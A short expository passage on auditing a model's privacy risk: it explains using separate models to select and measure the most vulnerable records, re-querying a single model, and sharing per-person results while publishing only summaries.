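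The highest result in a large sample is partly luck. Liu and colleagues therefore used one set of models to pick the most vulnerable records and other models to measure them. A developer with only one model can query it again about the people with the highest rates and report the new figures. The developer should give each person their own result and publish only the summary, because a list of names would show attackers whom to ask the model about.
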